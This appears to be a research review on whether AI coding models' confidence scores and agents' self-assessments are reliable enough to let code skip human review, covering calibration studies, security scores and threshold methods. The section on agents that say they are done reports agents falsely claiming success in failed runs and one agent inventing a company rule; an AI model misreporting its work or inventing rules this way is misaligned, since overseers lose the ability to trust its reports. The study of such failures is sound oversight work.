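Google's newer Gemini model had less than half the expected calibration error (ECE) of the older one, but only because it solved more problems. Its stated confidence was no better calibrated than if it had claimed certainty every time, and it was worse than the older model at ranking correct programs above incorrect ones. As models solve more problems, their ECE can keep falling without their confidence scores becoming more useful for deciding which code needs human review.

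Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, had an ECE about a third of what it would have had by always stating 100% confidence, and the highest AUROC of the four models. The Brier scores Zhang and colleagues report imply a skill score of about 0.24 for Claude and −0.19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's stated confidence, without rescaling, therefore did better on these problems than anything Spiess and colleagues got for working code, even after they rescaled their scores. The tasks and models both differ between the two studies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the model.

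Training can account for differences like this. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, worked with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested it on four sets of programming problems. At the start it solved 46% of them, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.418. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model only for correct answers, raised the success rate to 58% and cut the ECE to 0.182, though the ECE varied a lot between training runs. Another method also rewards accurate confidence. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $s$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

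$$r = y - (s - y)^2$$

A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 receives a reward of −0.81, while the same answer with a confidence of 0.1 receives −0.01. Training with this reward lowered the ECE to 0.075, although the model solved slightly fewer problems (55%). The improvement depended on the training material. When the researchers used the same reward to train the model on mathematics and then tested it on code, the ECE was 0.228.

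Stated numbers are also hard to use as thresholds because the model used only a handful of values and often gave correct and incorrect programs the same one. After one kind of calibration training, half of the programs got the highest value, so a team could not have set a threshold that passed only the safest quarter. The probabilities the model assigns to each possible number contain some of the missing detail. When Fan and colleagues used them to compute a weighted average of those numbers, the original model's AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.78 with no further training, though the ECE barely changed.

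Their own method trains the model to express its confidence through the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which gives hundreds of possible thresholds. On code, 88.5% of the programs in the higher-scoring half were correct, compared with 57% using the original model's stated numbers. In the \$2,000 case from the previous section, skipping review pays only if fewer than 10% of the changes just above the threshold are faulty. Here 11.5% of the top half were faulty, and the rate was presumably higher near the bottom of that half. A threshold strict enough for that case would let far fewer than half of the programs skip review, and possibly none.

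### Scores that use more than one sample

Agreement between repeated samples often ranks code better than a model's stated confidence does. Zhang and colleagues measured the textual similarity of ten samples and got AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.80 on LiveCodeBench, higher than stated confidence for every model except Claude. The ECE was between 0.26 and 0.39, because text similarity is not a probability that the code works. A team would have to recalibrate the score before applying a cost threshold.

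Confidence methods built for code predict correctness better than methods borrowed from natural language. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combined three signals: uncertainty over individual tokens, agreement between outlines of the algorithm, and agreement in how the finished programs behave. Across five code models, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the strongest borrowed method. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* measures agreement among samples from several models, and reports that it correlates more strongly with correctness than agreement among samples from one model. This may be because a second model does not always repeat the first one's error in interpreting a task.

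The evidence for scores that take less computation is mixed. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) reports a strong link between uncertainty and incorrect code. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues found mostly weak links in three small models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Their one strong predictor was the share of sampled programs that passed the tests. They call this share P(True), but unlike the score of that name in the first section, it doesn't use the model's judgment. A team can compute it only if it already has good tests.

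Rakasi and colleagues also used uncertainty to decide when the model should try again. In five of six configurations, this reduced the share of problems solved by 3 to 10 percentage points, because the model often replaced a correct program with an incorrect one. Retrying until the tests passed helped in every configuration, but much of that gain was guaranteed because passing the tests was also the measure of success.

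### Does the score say anything about security?

A program can pass every functional test and still let an attacker read the database. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (June 2026) tested whether models' scores reflect this risk. It covered GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters. The tasks were 100 short Python problems, each designed to elicit a particular type of vulnerability, such as building a database command from unchecked user input. Each model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures (settings that control how random the output is), for a total of 36,000 programs.

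After the model wrote each program, the researchers used one prompt to ask it for the probability that the code worked and another to ask for the probability that it was secure. They then ran the program in a sealed environment, where they tested whether it did its job and tried to exploit it. They labelled a program secure only if it passed all the functional tests and no exploit succeeded.

| Model | Worked | Secure | ECE for "works" | ECE for "secure" |
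|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 14% | 0.57 | 0.41–0.46 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 54% | 17% | 0.43 | 0.16–0.25 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14% | 6% | 0.77 | 0.24–0.41 |

The last column gives ranges because the paper reports two different averages for security. By either average, all three models were overconfident about security, and even more so about whether the code worked. Changing the temperature made little difference.

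The paper's explanation is that vulnerabilities are often visible in the code, while a program may fail for reasons that aren't, such as a missing library or a different configuration. A simpler possible explanation is that the models gave lower scores for security, which were bound to be closer to the truth when so few programs were secure. In the set of figures that compares the two, the models' average scores were between 0.91 and 0.97 for "works" but only about 0.24 to 0.54 for "secure", calculated by adding each model's average overconfidence to its success rate. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it doesn't show whether secure programs tended to get higher scores than insecure ones from the same model.

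A mismatch between the prompt and the scoring also made the models look worse at judging security than they may be. The prompt told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but the researchers counted every program that failed those tests as insecure. When they looked only at working programs, the expected calibration error for security fell from 0.46 to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.25 to 0.15 for Gemini and from 0.41 to 0.29 for Qwen. These fairer figures are still too high to let the scores decide which code skips human review.

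High scores were especially unreliable. For GPT-4o-mini, 34% of all programs were insecure but had a security score of at least 0.8. The paper's discussion treats this as the failure rate among high-scoring programs, but that rate must be at least about 70%. Only 14% of all programs were secure, so the insecure programs would outnumber them in that range even if they had all scored at least 0.8. The same calculation gives at least 51% for Gemini and 86% for Qwen. These numbers include programs that didn't work, which good functional tests would have caught.

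Other kinds of score did no better. Token probabilities had an ECE of about 0.80, as expected, because they are high for nearly all code. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to list possible vulnerabilities before giving a number, its ECE fell from 0.55 at the lowest temperature to roughly 0.07 at higher ones. However, its Brier score at the highest temperature was 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 from giving every program the success rate as its score. The agreement score had a near-zero ECE because the researchers calculated it from the test results, as the share of a task's 20 programs that turned out to be secure.

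Scores were even less accurate in real projects. The researchers gave the models 125 descriptions of known vulnerabilities in C, Java, PHP and Python projects, with up to 50,000 tokens of the surrounding code, and asked for a patch for each. The ECE for security was about 0.7 for all three models. Part of the increase came from patches that didn't build, which counted as insecure, but the ECE was still about 0.5 among the patches that did build.

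Using low security scores to trigger automatic repair also worked poorly. When a recalibrated score fell below 0.5, the researchers sent the program back to the model and told it to fix any vulnerabilities. At most 2.4% of the flagged programs became secure, and the repairs broke about 70% of GPT-4o-mini's and Qwen's previously working programs. If low scores are useful here, it is for deciding when a person should review the code.

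GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash were no longer leading models when the researchers ran the experiments in February 2026. Newer models may judge security better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is better at judging code for competition problems, but that result comes from LiveCodeBench, which has no exploit tests and so can't show whether the model also judges security better.

### Which scores come closest to usable

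Scores have been most reliable so far when a recent model states its confidence on a self-contained problem with a complete description and thorough tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE of 0.055 would be good enough for deciding which programs to read first. To let programs skip review, a team would still need to check a sample of those scoring just above its threshold. For models whose stated confidence is less well calibrated, agreement between samples is a better starting point if the team can run the extra generations and has results to recalibrate on.

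Line completion is harder to score. Adding similar examples to the prompt helps, which suggests that a team needs records from its own codebase. For one-line repairs, Spiess and colleagues found no score that was clearly better than using the success rate itself. Present evidence does not justify letting any code skip review on the basis of a security score.

A score that perfectly predicts whether code works can still be misleading about whether it is secure. In the security study, about 39% of GPT-4o-mini's working programs were secure, as were 31% of Gemini's and 44% of Qwen's. Accepting only programs that were certain to work would therefore have let through more insecure programs than secure ones from every model. The study's tasks were chosen to provoke vulnerabilities, so everyday code should be secure more often, but a team would need to test its own code for security to find out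 how much more often.

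## Can coding agents tell whether their own patches work?

A coding agent can take dozens of steps to fix one bug, including searching the project, reading and editing files, and running commands. A mistake at any step can spoil the patch. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong beyond repair, the run succeeds about 61% of the time. At 2% per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time, so a small error in estimating the risk per step causes a large error in estimating the run's chance of success.

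In general, let $\lambda_t$ be the chance that step $t$ fails when every earlier step has succeeded. If the agent can't repair a failed step, a run of $T$ steps succeeds with probability

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\lambda_t)$$

Lin and colleagues show that multiplying the steps' ordinary confidence scores doesn't give the probability that the whole run succeeds, even when every score is calibrated. Suppose a single coin toss decides two steps, and each succeeds half the time. A score of 0.5 for each step is calibrated, and the product is 0.25. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

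Wrong steps tended to cluster in the same runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a planning program can check whether each action takes the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives an estimate of 49% for runs with no wrong step in those 20, but the actual figure was 62%. Multiplying a model's stated confidence in each step adds a second error, because any overconfidence compounds. In a separate test on chains of four questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains.

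Asking for one number at the end avoids the multiplication but doesn't show where a mistake occurred. In the household runs that contained a mistake, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. On average, both models stated about 85% confidence in that action. The agents later recovered the lost progress in about 60% of these runs but completed the task in 10% or fewer, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps spent undoing the mistake.

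### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' predictions on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic changes to software projects. The average task required changes to 107 lines across four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the patches, and a patch counted as successful if it passed the task's tests.

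A reviewing agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it saw the task description and could browse the code. During the work, it judged the run so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch applied to the code. The reviewer could read and search files but couldn't run anything, so it had no access to test results.

The researchers also tried a different prompt after the work was done, telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Some averages in the table are calculated from the reported overconfidence.

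| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Patches that passed* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |
| Average estimate, before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate, after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate, after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
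| ECE, after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, after a bug search | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

After an ordinary review, the models predicted pass rates 2 to 3.5 times the actual rates. A gate that accepted every patch they scored at 0.7 or higher would have let through 72% of the patches that failed. Every Brier score in the study was worse than the model would have received by assigning its overall success rate to every patch. The best skill score, for Claude after a bug search, was about −0.3, where 0 would match that constant estimate.

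The AUROCs are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 100 tasks are too few to measure them precisely. The 95% interval for GPT's ordinary review, for example, runs from 0.46 to 0.70. All three models ranked patches slightly better when they made their estimates before seeing the patch, but the intervals overlap heavily. The study therefore suggests that reading the patch added little, but it doesn't establish that a reviewer does better without seeing it.

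Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before seeing a patch, the reviewer estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of a Chromium option. After reading a reasonable-looking patch that in fact failed, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%.

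Confidence estimates made during a run changed a lot but did little to predict whether the run would succeed. Between the one-quarter and three-quarter points, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones, so a rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped good runs at least as often as bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run.

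A second model's opinion was not much help either. Before starting work, the three models agreed on whether the patch would pass for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 percentage points respectively, so GPT's higher ratings for its own patches may not be favouritism. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so a team can't fix the problem just by having a different company's model do the review.

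### Asking for bugs

The bug-search prompt reduced overconfidence for all three models. In one task, a patch was supposed to make a missing identifier appear in the search results of Open Library, an online book catalogue, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it a 25% chance. Bug-search reviews took nearly twice as many steps and cost \$0.52 each instead of \$0.23, which is still trivial compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

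A lower average confidence score can come from better judgment or from lowering every score. To find out which, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the new prompt lowered the scores of good and bad patches. GPT's scores fell by 0.11 for patches that passed and 0.12 for patches that failed, so the prompt lowered its confidence without making it better at telling the two apart. Claude's scores fell by 0.08 and 0.16, and Gemini's by 0.05 and 0.18. Both models' scores fell more for failing patches, as they should, but neither difference is statistically significant.

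Platt scaling, the curve-fitting method from the previous section, cut the ECE of GPT's ordinary review scores from 0.42 to 0.01 but left the AUROC at 0.58. Because the scores only weakly separate working patches from broken ones, they have to stay fairly close to the 35% success rate once calibrated. Few patches, if any, could then reach the 0.90 that the \$2,000 case requires.

Even after a bug search, 45% of the failed patches scored at least 0.7. The method takes little enough compute to run on every change, and a specific bug report like the one for Open Library gives a human something to check, which makes it much more useful than the score that comes with it.

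### When the agent can run its own code

The reviewers in that study could not run the program being changed, as a real agent usually can. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested agents that could. Five OpenAI models and five Anthropic models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of bugs from Python projects. They could make up to 70 tool calls per task, including calls to run Python and shell commands. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting the patch. The models were told that the accuracy of these estimates mattered, not success at the task.

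All ten models were overconfident. Every version of Claude Sonnet became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models with extra reasoning did no better than those without. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better in their final estimate than in the one they made after the first tool call.

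During a run, the Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting point. The models quickly became confident on the tasks they would solve, and more slowly became confident on the others too. For several of them, the AUROC recovered when the researchers asked for a new judgment after submission. A team that wants a confidence score from such an agent should therefore ask for one after the patch is finished instead of using the last estimate from the run.

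Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during the work in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, while the Sonnet models' confidence rose here. The studies used different models and tasks. In one, a model reviewed a partial run, while in the other, the agent reported its confidence partway through its own work. Whatever the cause, a team can't assume that rising or falling confidence means the same thing in different setups.

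Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine short programming jobs in a row, paying \$1 for a correct solution and charging \$1 for a wrong one, with jobs chosen so that the model could solve half of them. The model saw the result of each job it accepted. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the jobs and made more money, but it got no better at telling which jobs it could do, as measured by AUROC, and it still predicted success more than half the time. Feeding an agent its past failures might similarly make it send more patches to review without making the patches that skip review any safer.

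### Does the uncertainty belong to the task or the step?

If most runs went wrong at a recognisable moment, a team could look for that moment instead of relying on a final score. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for such moments in the first part of an agent's job, which is to find the files that need to change. They took 190 intermediate points from runs on 38 tasks, restarted the agent eight times from each point, and measured how much the outcomes varied.

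Some tasks were unpredictable throughout and others were not. After the researchers removed a mathematical link between the average outcome and its spread, the task explained 64% of the differences in unpredictability, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The step's position and the tool the agent was using explained almost nothing. The researchers also built a separate model to predict the agent's next action, but its uncertainty was not usefully related to how much the final outcome varied.

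A reviewer can see the task from the start, so its effect on the outcome is consistent with the finding that estimates made before the work are about as good as those made after it. But hard tasks are also difficult to recognise. When He and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from the task and the structure of the code, the AUROC on unfamiliar projects was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Their measurements were also coarse, with half of the segments showing no variation in eight repeats. The experiment covered only finding the right files, which is one part of writing a patch.

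Asking a language model to find the mistake in the log is also risky. He and colleagues had a judge model pick the step to blame, once with the later steps hidden and once with the whole run visible. When the judge could see the whole run, it blamed a later step in 59 of 70 runs, with an average shift of about half the run's length. Two other judge models showed the same shift. An engineer who starts from the step such a judge blames may therefore start too late in the run.

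Lin and colleagues tracked agents' stated confidence through longer tasks, though not coding tasks. The agents either searched for documents to answer questions or did chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Each gap below is the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate.

| Model and task | Success rate | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
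| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Overconfidence grew in every case towards the end of the run, when a gate would use the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest and most recent of these models, answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, but its overall calibration error was twice as large. Its figure for late in the run comes from only 13 estimates, because it usually finished quickly. Qwen2.5-32B's overall expected calibration error of 0.125 looked moderate partly because early underconfidence offset later overconfidence.

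The researchers compared these estimates with a predictor that only counted the agent's steps. On the household task, where failing runs tend to be longer, the step count had an AUROC of about 0.76 for both models. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama, which was typically more confident in the runs that failed. On the question-answering task, Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the step count, which was no better than guessing. A team can make this comparison with logs it already has, and a confidence score that doesn't predict success better than the step count isn't worth using in a gate.

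### Agents that say they are done

Many agents end by saying the work is complete rather than giving a probability. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claimed success in runs that had failed. The rate was 45–48% in two areas of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, but 3% in its telecom tasks, where the simulated customer also has to act. For coding agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the rate was 75.8% among those that stated whether they had succeeded.

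Language models that reviewed these runs were poor at spotting the false claims. No combination of five judge models and five kinds of prompt had an AUROC above 0.65 on tau2-bench, even with the full task specification, and on AppWorld the judges reached only 0.54. Simple detectors based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld, on tasks they hadn't seen. Advani found that the judges relied on confident closing language or on how much the agent had done, without checking whether the task's data had changed. Advani recommends the word-frequency detectors for choosing which runs to inspect. A team would have to train its own, because the detectors need labelled runs from the same kind of work.

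Agents may be confident in wrong solutions because the feedback they get doesn't reveal every kind of mistake. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gave a coding agent tasks in business-management software, and it almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. A misspelled field name produces an error message, so the agent can fix it, but a breach of company policy produces no message. In one case, the agent made up a rule to store damaged LED boards in a fridge and wrote working code to apply it. The paper suggests that agents learn to treat code that runs as a finished task because training on code rewards passing tests and running without errors.

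The problem persists in recent work. *AgentSWE* (October 2026) had coding agents build other AI agents, then tested the results on new cases. The best builder averaged 19.1 on building from scratch and 31.6 on editing an existing agent. Some of the programs looked complete but didn't work, and some builders claimed to have finished things that, according to their own records, they hadn't. These results make it harder to attribute the problem to older models being weaker at judging themselves, though a false claim of completion is a different measure from a calibrated probability.

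### When the tests are wrong

All these results depend on the labels, and tests can reject a sound patch. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes how the creators of SWE-bench Verified collected changes that maintainers had merged to fix a reported issue, and kept those with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. Human engineers then removed tasks with vague descriptions or overly restrictive tests. For example, a test may require a function name that the original programmer chose but the task never mentioned.

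SWE-bench Pro has the same weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken, so some of the patches that Kaddour and colleagues counted as failures may have been good. Suppose 30 of their 100 tasks were broken and, in the case most generous to the models, every patch for those tasks was sound but failed the tests. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. After an ordinary review, the models predicted 73%, 77% and 61%, so all three would still be overconfident, although Claude only slightly.

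Bad labels could have made the models look worse at telling working patches from faulty ones. If the 30 wrongly failed patches received the same range of scores as the patches that passed, they would pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Correcting for this would raise GPT's AUROC for ordinary review from 0.58 to about 0.65, and Claude's after a bug search from 0.64 to about 0.74. These are upper estimates, because an agent can also write a bad patch for a broken task, so some of the 30 could really be faulty. Scores this accurate would help reviewers decide which patches to read first, but 0.74 only matches Scorer B in the first section, whose best group was still 10% faulty.

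### When passing the tests isn't enough

A patch can also pass its tests even though a maintainer would refuse to merge it. A benchmark's tests mostly check the behaviour that the original programmer thought of. A maintainer also has to consider whether the patch solves the problem in other cases, fits the project's design and leaves code that others can maintain. The builders in *AgentSWE* often fitted their work to the examples they could see and failed on new ones. Code can also pass functional tests and still be insecure, as the previous section showed.

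This gap weakens one argument for dropping human review. *The End of Code Review* cites the rise in SWE-bench results as its most direct evidence that agents can replace human reviewers. An early GPT-4 system solved about 1.7% of the tasks, and the best agents in late 2025 solved over 70%. Agents have become far better at writing patches that pass the benchmark's tests, but these figures don't measure how many of those patches a maintainer would accept, or whether an agent can tell which ones.

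The gap also limits any score that predicts test results. If maintainers would accept 90% of the patches that pass, then even a patch certain to pass has only a 90% chance of being fit to merge. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.95 for passing the tests would mean a chance of about 0.86. In the \$2,000 case, where the threshold is 0.90, the patch certain to pass would only break even, and the patch scored 0.95 would need a review.

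But not every rejected patch would have cost \$2,000. A maintainer may turn down a patch because it duplicates an existing function, which costs far less than an outage. A team that gates patches on a score should therefore label its past patches by whether they caused the kind of failure whose cost it used to set the threshold. If that failure is an outage, the team needs to know what happened after release, because a patch can pass its tests and win a maintainer's approval and still cause one.

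## Can recalibration or statistical guarantees make the scores safe to use?

A team that has checked enough past changes can use the results to recalibrate the scores, usually with Platt scaling. Or it can leave the scores as they are and look for a threshold above which few enough changes were faulty. Conformal risk control does this with a statistical guarantee.

### How Platt scaling works

The curve that Spiess and colleagues fitted used $\ln s$. The usual version of Platt scaling takes the raw score $s$ directly:

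$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ws + \beta)}}$$

To fit the curve, the team records the raw score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ (1 if correct, 0 if not) of each output it has checked. An optimiser then finds the $w$ and $\beta$ that make the recorded outcomes most probable, which means minimising

$$-\sum_i \bigl[\, y_i \ln s'_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-s'_i) \,\bigr]$$

The team freezes these two numbers and applies the curve to new outputs.

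Scorer C from the first section gave 0.99 to 50 patches, of which 45 were correct, and 0.8 to another 50, of which 25 were correct. Fitting the curve to those 100 patches gives $w \approx 11.56$ and $\beta \approx -9.25$, which maps a raw score of 0.99 to 0.9 and a raw score of 0.8 to 0.5. A new patch with a raw score of 0.9 would get a recalibrated score of 0.76.

Since $w$ is positive, a higher raw score always gives a higher recalibrated one. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, point out that this kind of recalibration can't change which outputs a gate accepts at a given coverage. Scorer C's AUROC is 0.74 before and after recalibration. Recalibration helps when the team sets a threshold from its costs. A threshold of 0.8 passed all 100 patches on the raw scores but passes only the better 50 on the recalibrated ones. Five of those 50 are still faulty, and no choice of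 $w$ and $\beta$ could identify them.

If the fitted $w$ is negative, the ranking reverses. This would have raised the AUROC of Llama-3.1-8B's confidence on its household tasks from 0.29 to 0.71, as long as the model stayed more confident when it failed than when it succeeded.

### Local curves and scores for parts of an edit

A single curve gives every raw score of 0.9 the same corrected score, whatever the kind of change. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (April 2026) tests an alternative called local Platt scaling. An embedding model turns each task and its revised code into a list of numbers, which the method compresses to 20 numbers. The method then clusters examples with similar numbers and similar raw scores, and fits each cluster $k$ its own curve with parameters $w_k$ and $\beta_k$. A new output uses the curve of its nearest neighbour's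 cluster. If it fits no cluster, it uses the curve for the whole dataset or keeps its raw score.

Local scaling can alter the ranking because it fits a separate curve to each type of change. Suppose a variable renaming with a raw score of 0.80 has a 95% chance of being correct, while a change to concurrent code with a raw score of 0.85 has a 60% chance. After local scaling, the renaming ranks above the concurrency change.

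The study also tests three scores that focus on the least probable tokens in an edit, because a model revising code copies most of its tokens and assigns them probabilities near 1. Two of these scores, the lowest token probability and the average of the K lowest, appeared in the first section. The third also accounts for how much the model attended to each low-probability token while generating the rest, since a mistake in a heavily attended token is more likely to spread.

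The researchers tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks covered 777 bugs and 1,041 vulnerabilities that a static analyser (a tool that checks code without running it) had flagged in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, plus 900 review comments asking for a change. Using the lowest token probability as the confidence score worked best overall. The table gives the range of this score's expected calibration error (ECE) across the models.

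| Task | What counted as correct | ECE, one curve | ECE, local curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | Identical to the original fix | 0.04–0.07 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Bug repair | Closer to the original fix | 0.04–0.08 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Vulnerability repair | Closer to the original fix | 0.01–0.06 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Vulnerability repair | Passes the analyser's checks | 0.03–0.07 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Review comments | Identical to the original revision | 0.06–0.21 | 0.06–0.16 |
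| Review comments | Closer to the original revision | 0.09–0.26 | 0.06–0.18 |

The one-curve range in the fourth row leaves out two models whose scores all fell into a single bin. The paper reports local results for the cluster settings that did best on its calibration measures, so part of the small improvement may come from that choice.

For bug repairs, the reported Brier scores imply skill scores of about 0.06 to 0.32 for predicting an identical fix, while Spiess and colleagues never got above 0.05 on repairs. However, token probabilities predict whether code resembles a programmer's text better than they predict whether it works, and every row of the table except the analyser's checks measures resemblance. For those checks, the implied skill scores are within about 0.05 of zero with one curve and at most about 0.07 with local curves. The calibration error in that row is very low, but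 the score barely helps predict which vulnerability repairs pass.

A difference between datasets probably explains much of the high error on review comments, which the paper attributes to greater variety among the comments. The curves for bugs and vulnerabilities came from the same benchmark as the test cases, while the curves for comments came from a separate, noisier collection. For CodeLlama-70B, the recalibrated average token probability fell into only two of ten bins but had an ECE of 0.31. A score that varies so little can hardly be that far off unless the model's success rate differed greatly between the two collections.

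### Better calibration, same decisions

Rathnasuriya and Yang (October 2026) measured how often better calibration leads to better decisions about what to accept. They tested 13 measures of uncertainty and three recalibration methods on seven code models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models labelled existing code rather than writing it. In one task, they judged whether a C function was vulnerable and were right 60–64% of the time. In the other, they predicted whether a program would run correctly, give wrong output, time out or crash, and were right 76–85% of the time.

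To measure usefulness, they removed the least confident predictions step by step and recorded the accuracy of the rest. The area under the resulting curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. Removing predictions in random order would give an area equal to the model's overall accuracy, so a useful score must produce a larger area.

For CodeBERT, one of the smaller models, several confidence measures had an area of about 0.754 on vulnerability detection, well above the model's accuracy of 0.63. Their ECEs ranged from 0.12 to over 0.35. Recalibrating one measure, the entropy of the model's predictions, cut its ECE from 0.13 to 0.02 but left its area at about 0.754, so a team would have accepted almost the same predictions, including the same mistakes.

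The most extreme case was a measure called mutual information on the second task. Recalibration reduced its ECE for CodeBERT from 0.72 to 0.001, but across the models, its area after recalibration was only 0.77–0.84, compared with about 0.92 for ordinary confidence scores. The models' overall accuracies were in nearly the same range, so the recalibrated score ranked predictions about as well as a random order would.

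That result came from isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps instead of a smooth curve, so all the scores on one step become equal. If the gate's threshold falls on a large step, which of hundreds of predictions pass may depend on how the software breaks ties. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, sometimes made calibration worse. For example, it raised the ECE of CodeBERT's confidence on vulnerabilities from 0.15 to 0.20.

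Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend choosing the threshold on one labelled set, testing it on another, and examining the accepted cases directly. For a security gate, they suggest counting the vulnerable functions that the model accepted as safe, because an overall error rate also includes harmless false alarms.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control starts from the accepted cases. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a version with four steps:

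1. Choose a target error rate $\alpha$, an acceptable chance $\delta$ of missing it, and a list of candidate thresholds.
2. Starting with the strictest threshold, count the $n$ labelled outputs above it and find the share $\hat{e}$ that are wrong.
3. Add a margin for the luck of the sample. The simplest one, the Hoeffding bound, gives
$$U = \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$
4. If $U \le \alpha$, move to the next threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

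The guarantee is that

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{error rate among accepted outputs} > \alpha\bigr) \le \delta$$

The probability refers to the sample of labelled cases. If many teams followed the steps with $\delta = 0.1$, each with its own sample, at most about one in ten would choose a threshold whose true error rate was above the target. Stopping at the first failure matters because a team that tried every threshold and kept the loosest one that passed would have many chances to accept a bad one by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee for image classifiers also bounds the error rate from labelled cases.

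Like their method, this procedure works with uncalibrated scores, though it accepts fewer outputs if the score ranks them badly.

Suppose a team has reviewed 1,000 patches and sets both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 0.10.

| Threshold | Patches above it | Faulty | Error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.85 | 600 | 36 | 6.0% | 11.0% |

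The team would use 0.90. The observed error rate at 0.85 is also below the target, but the bound isn't.

A tighter bound would accept more. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact binomial bound. That bound is about 7.4% in the last row, so 0.85 would pass. With no failures, certifying a 10% target takes 22 cases under the exact bound and 150 under the Hoeffding bound.

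A threshold of 0.85 can pass the test and still be a poor choice, because the guarantee covers only the average over all the patches the gate accepts. Of the 100 patches between 0.85 and 0.90, 16 are faulty. In the \$2,000 case, skipping review of these patches saves \$100 per patch but adds \$160 per patch in expected losses.

### Declining coding tasks

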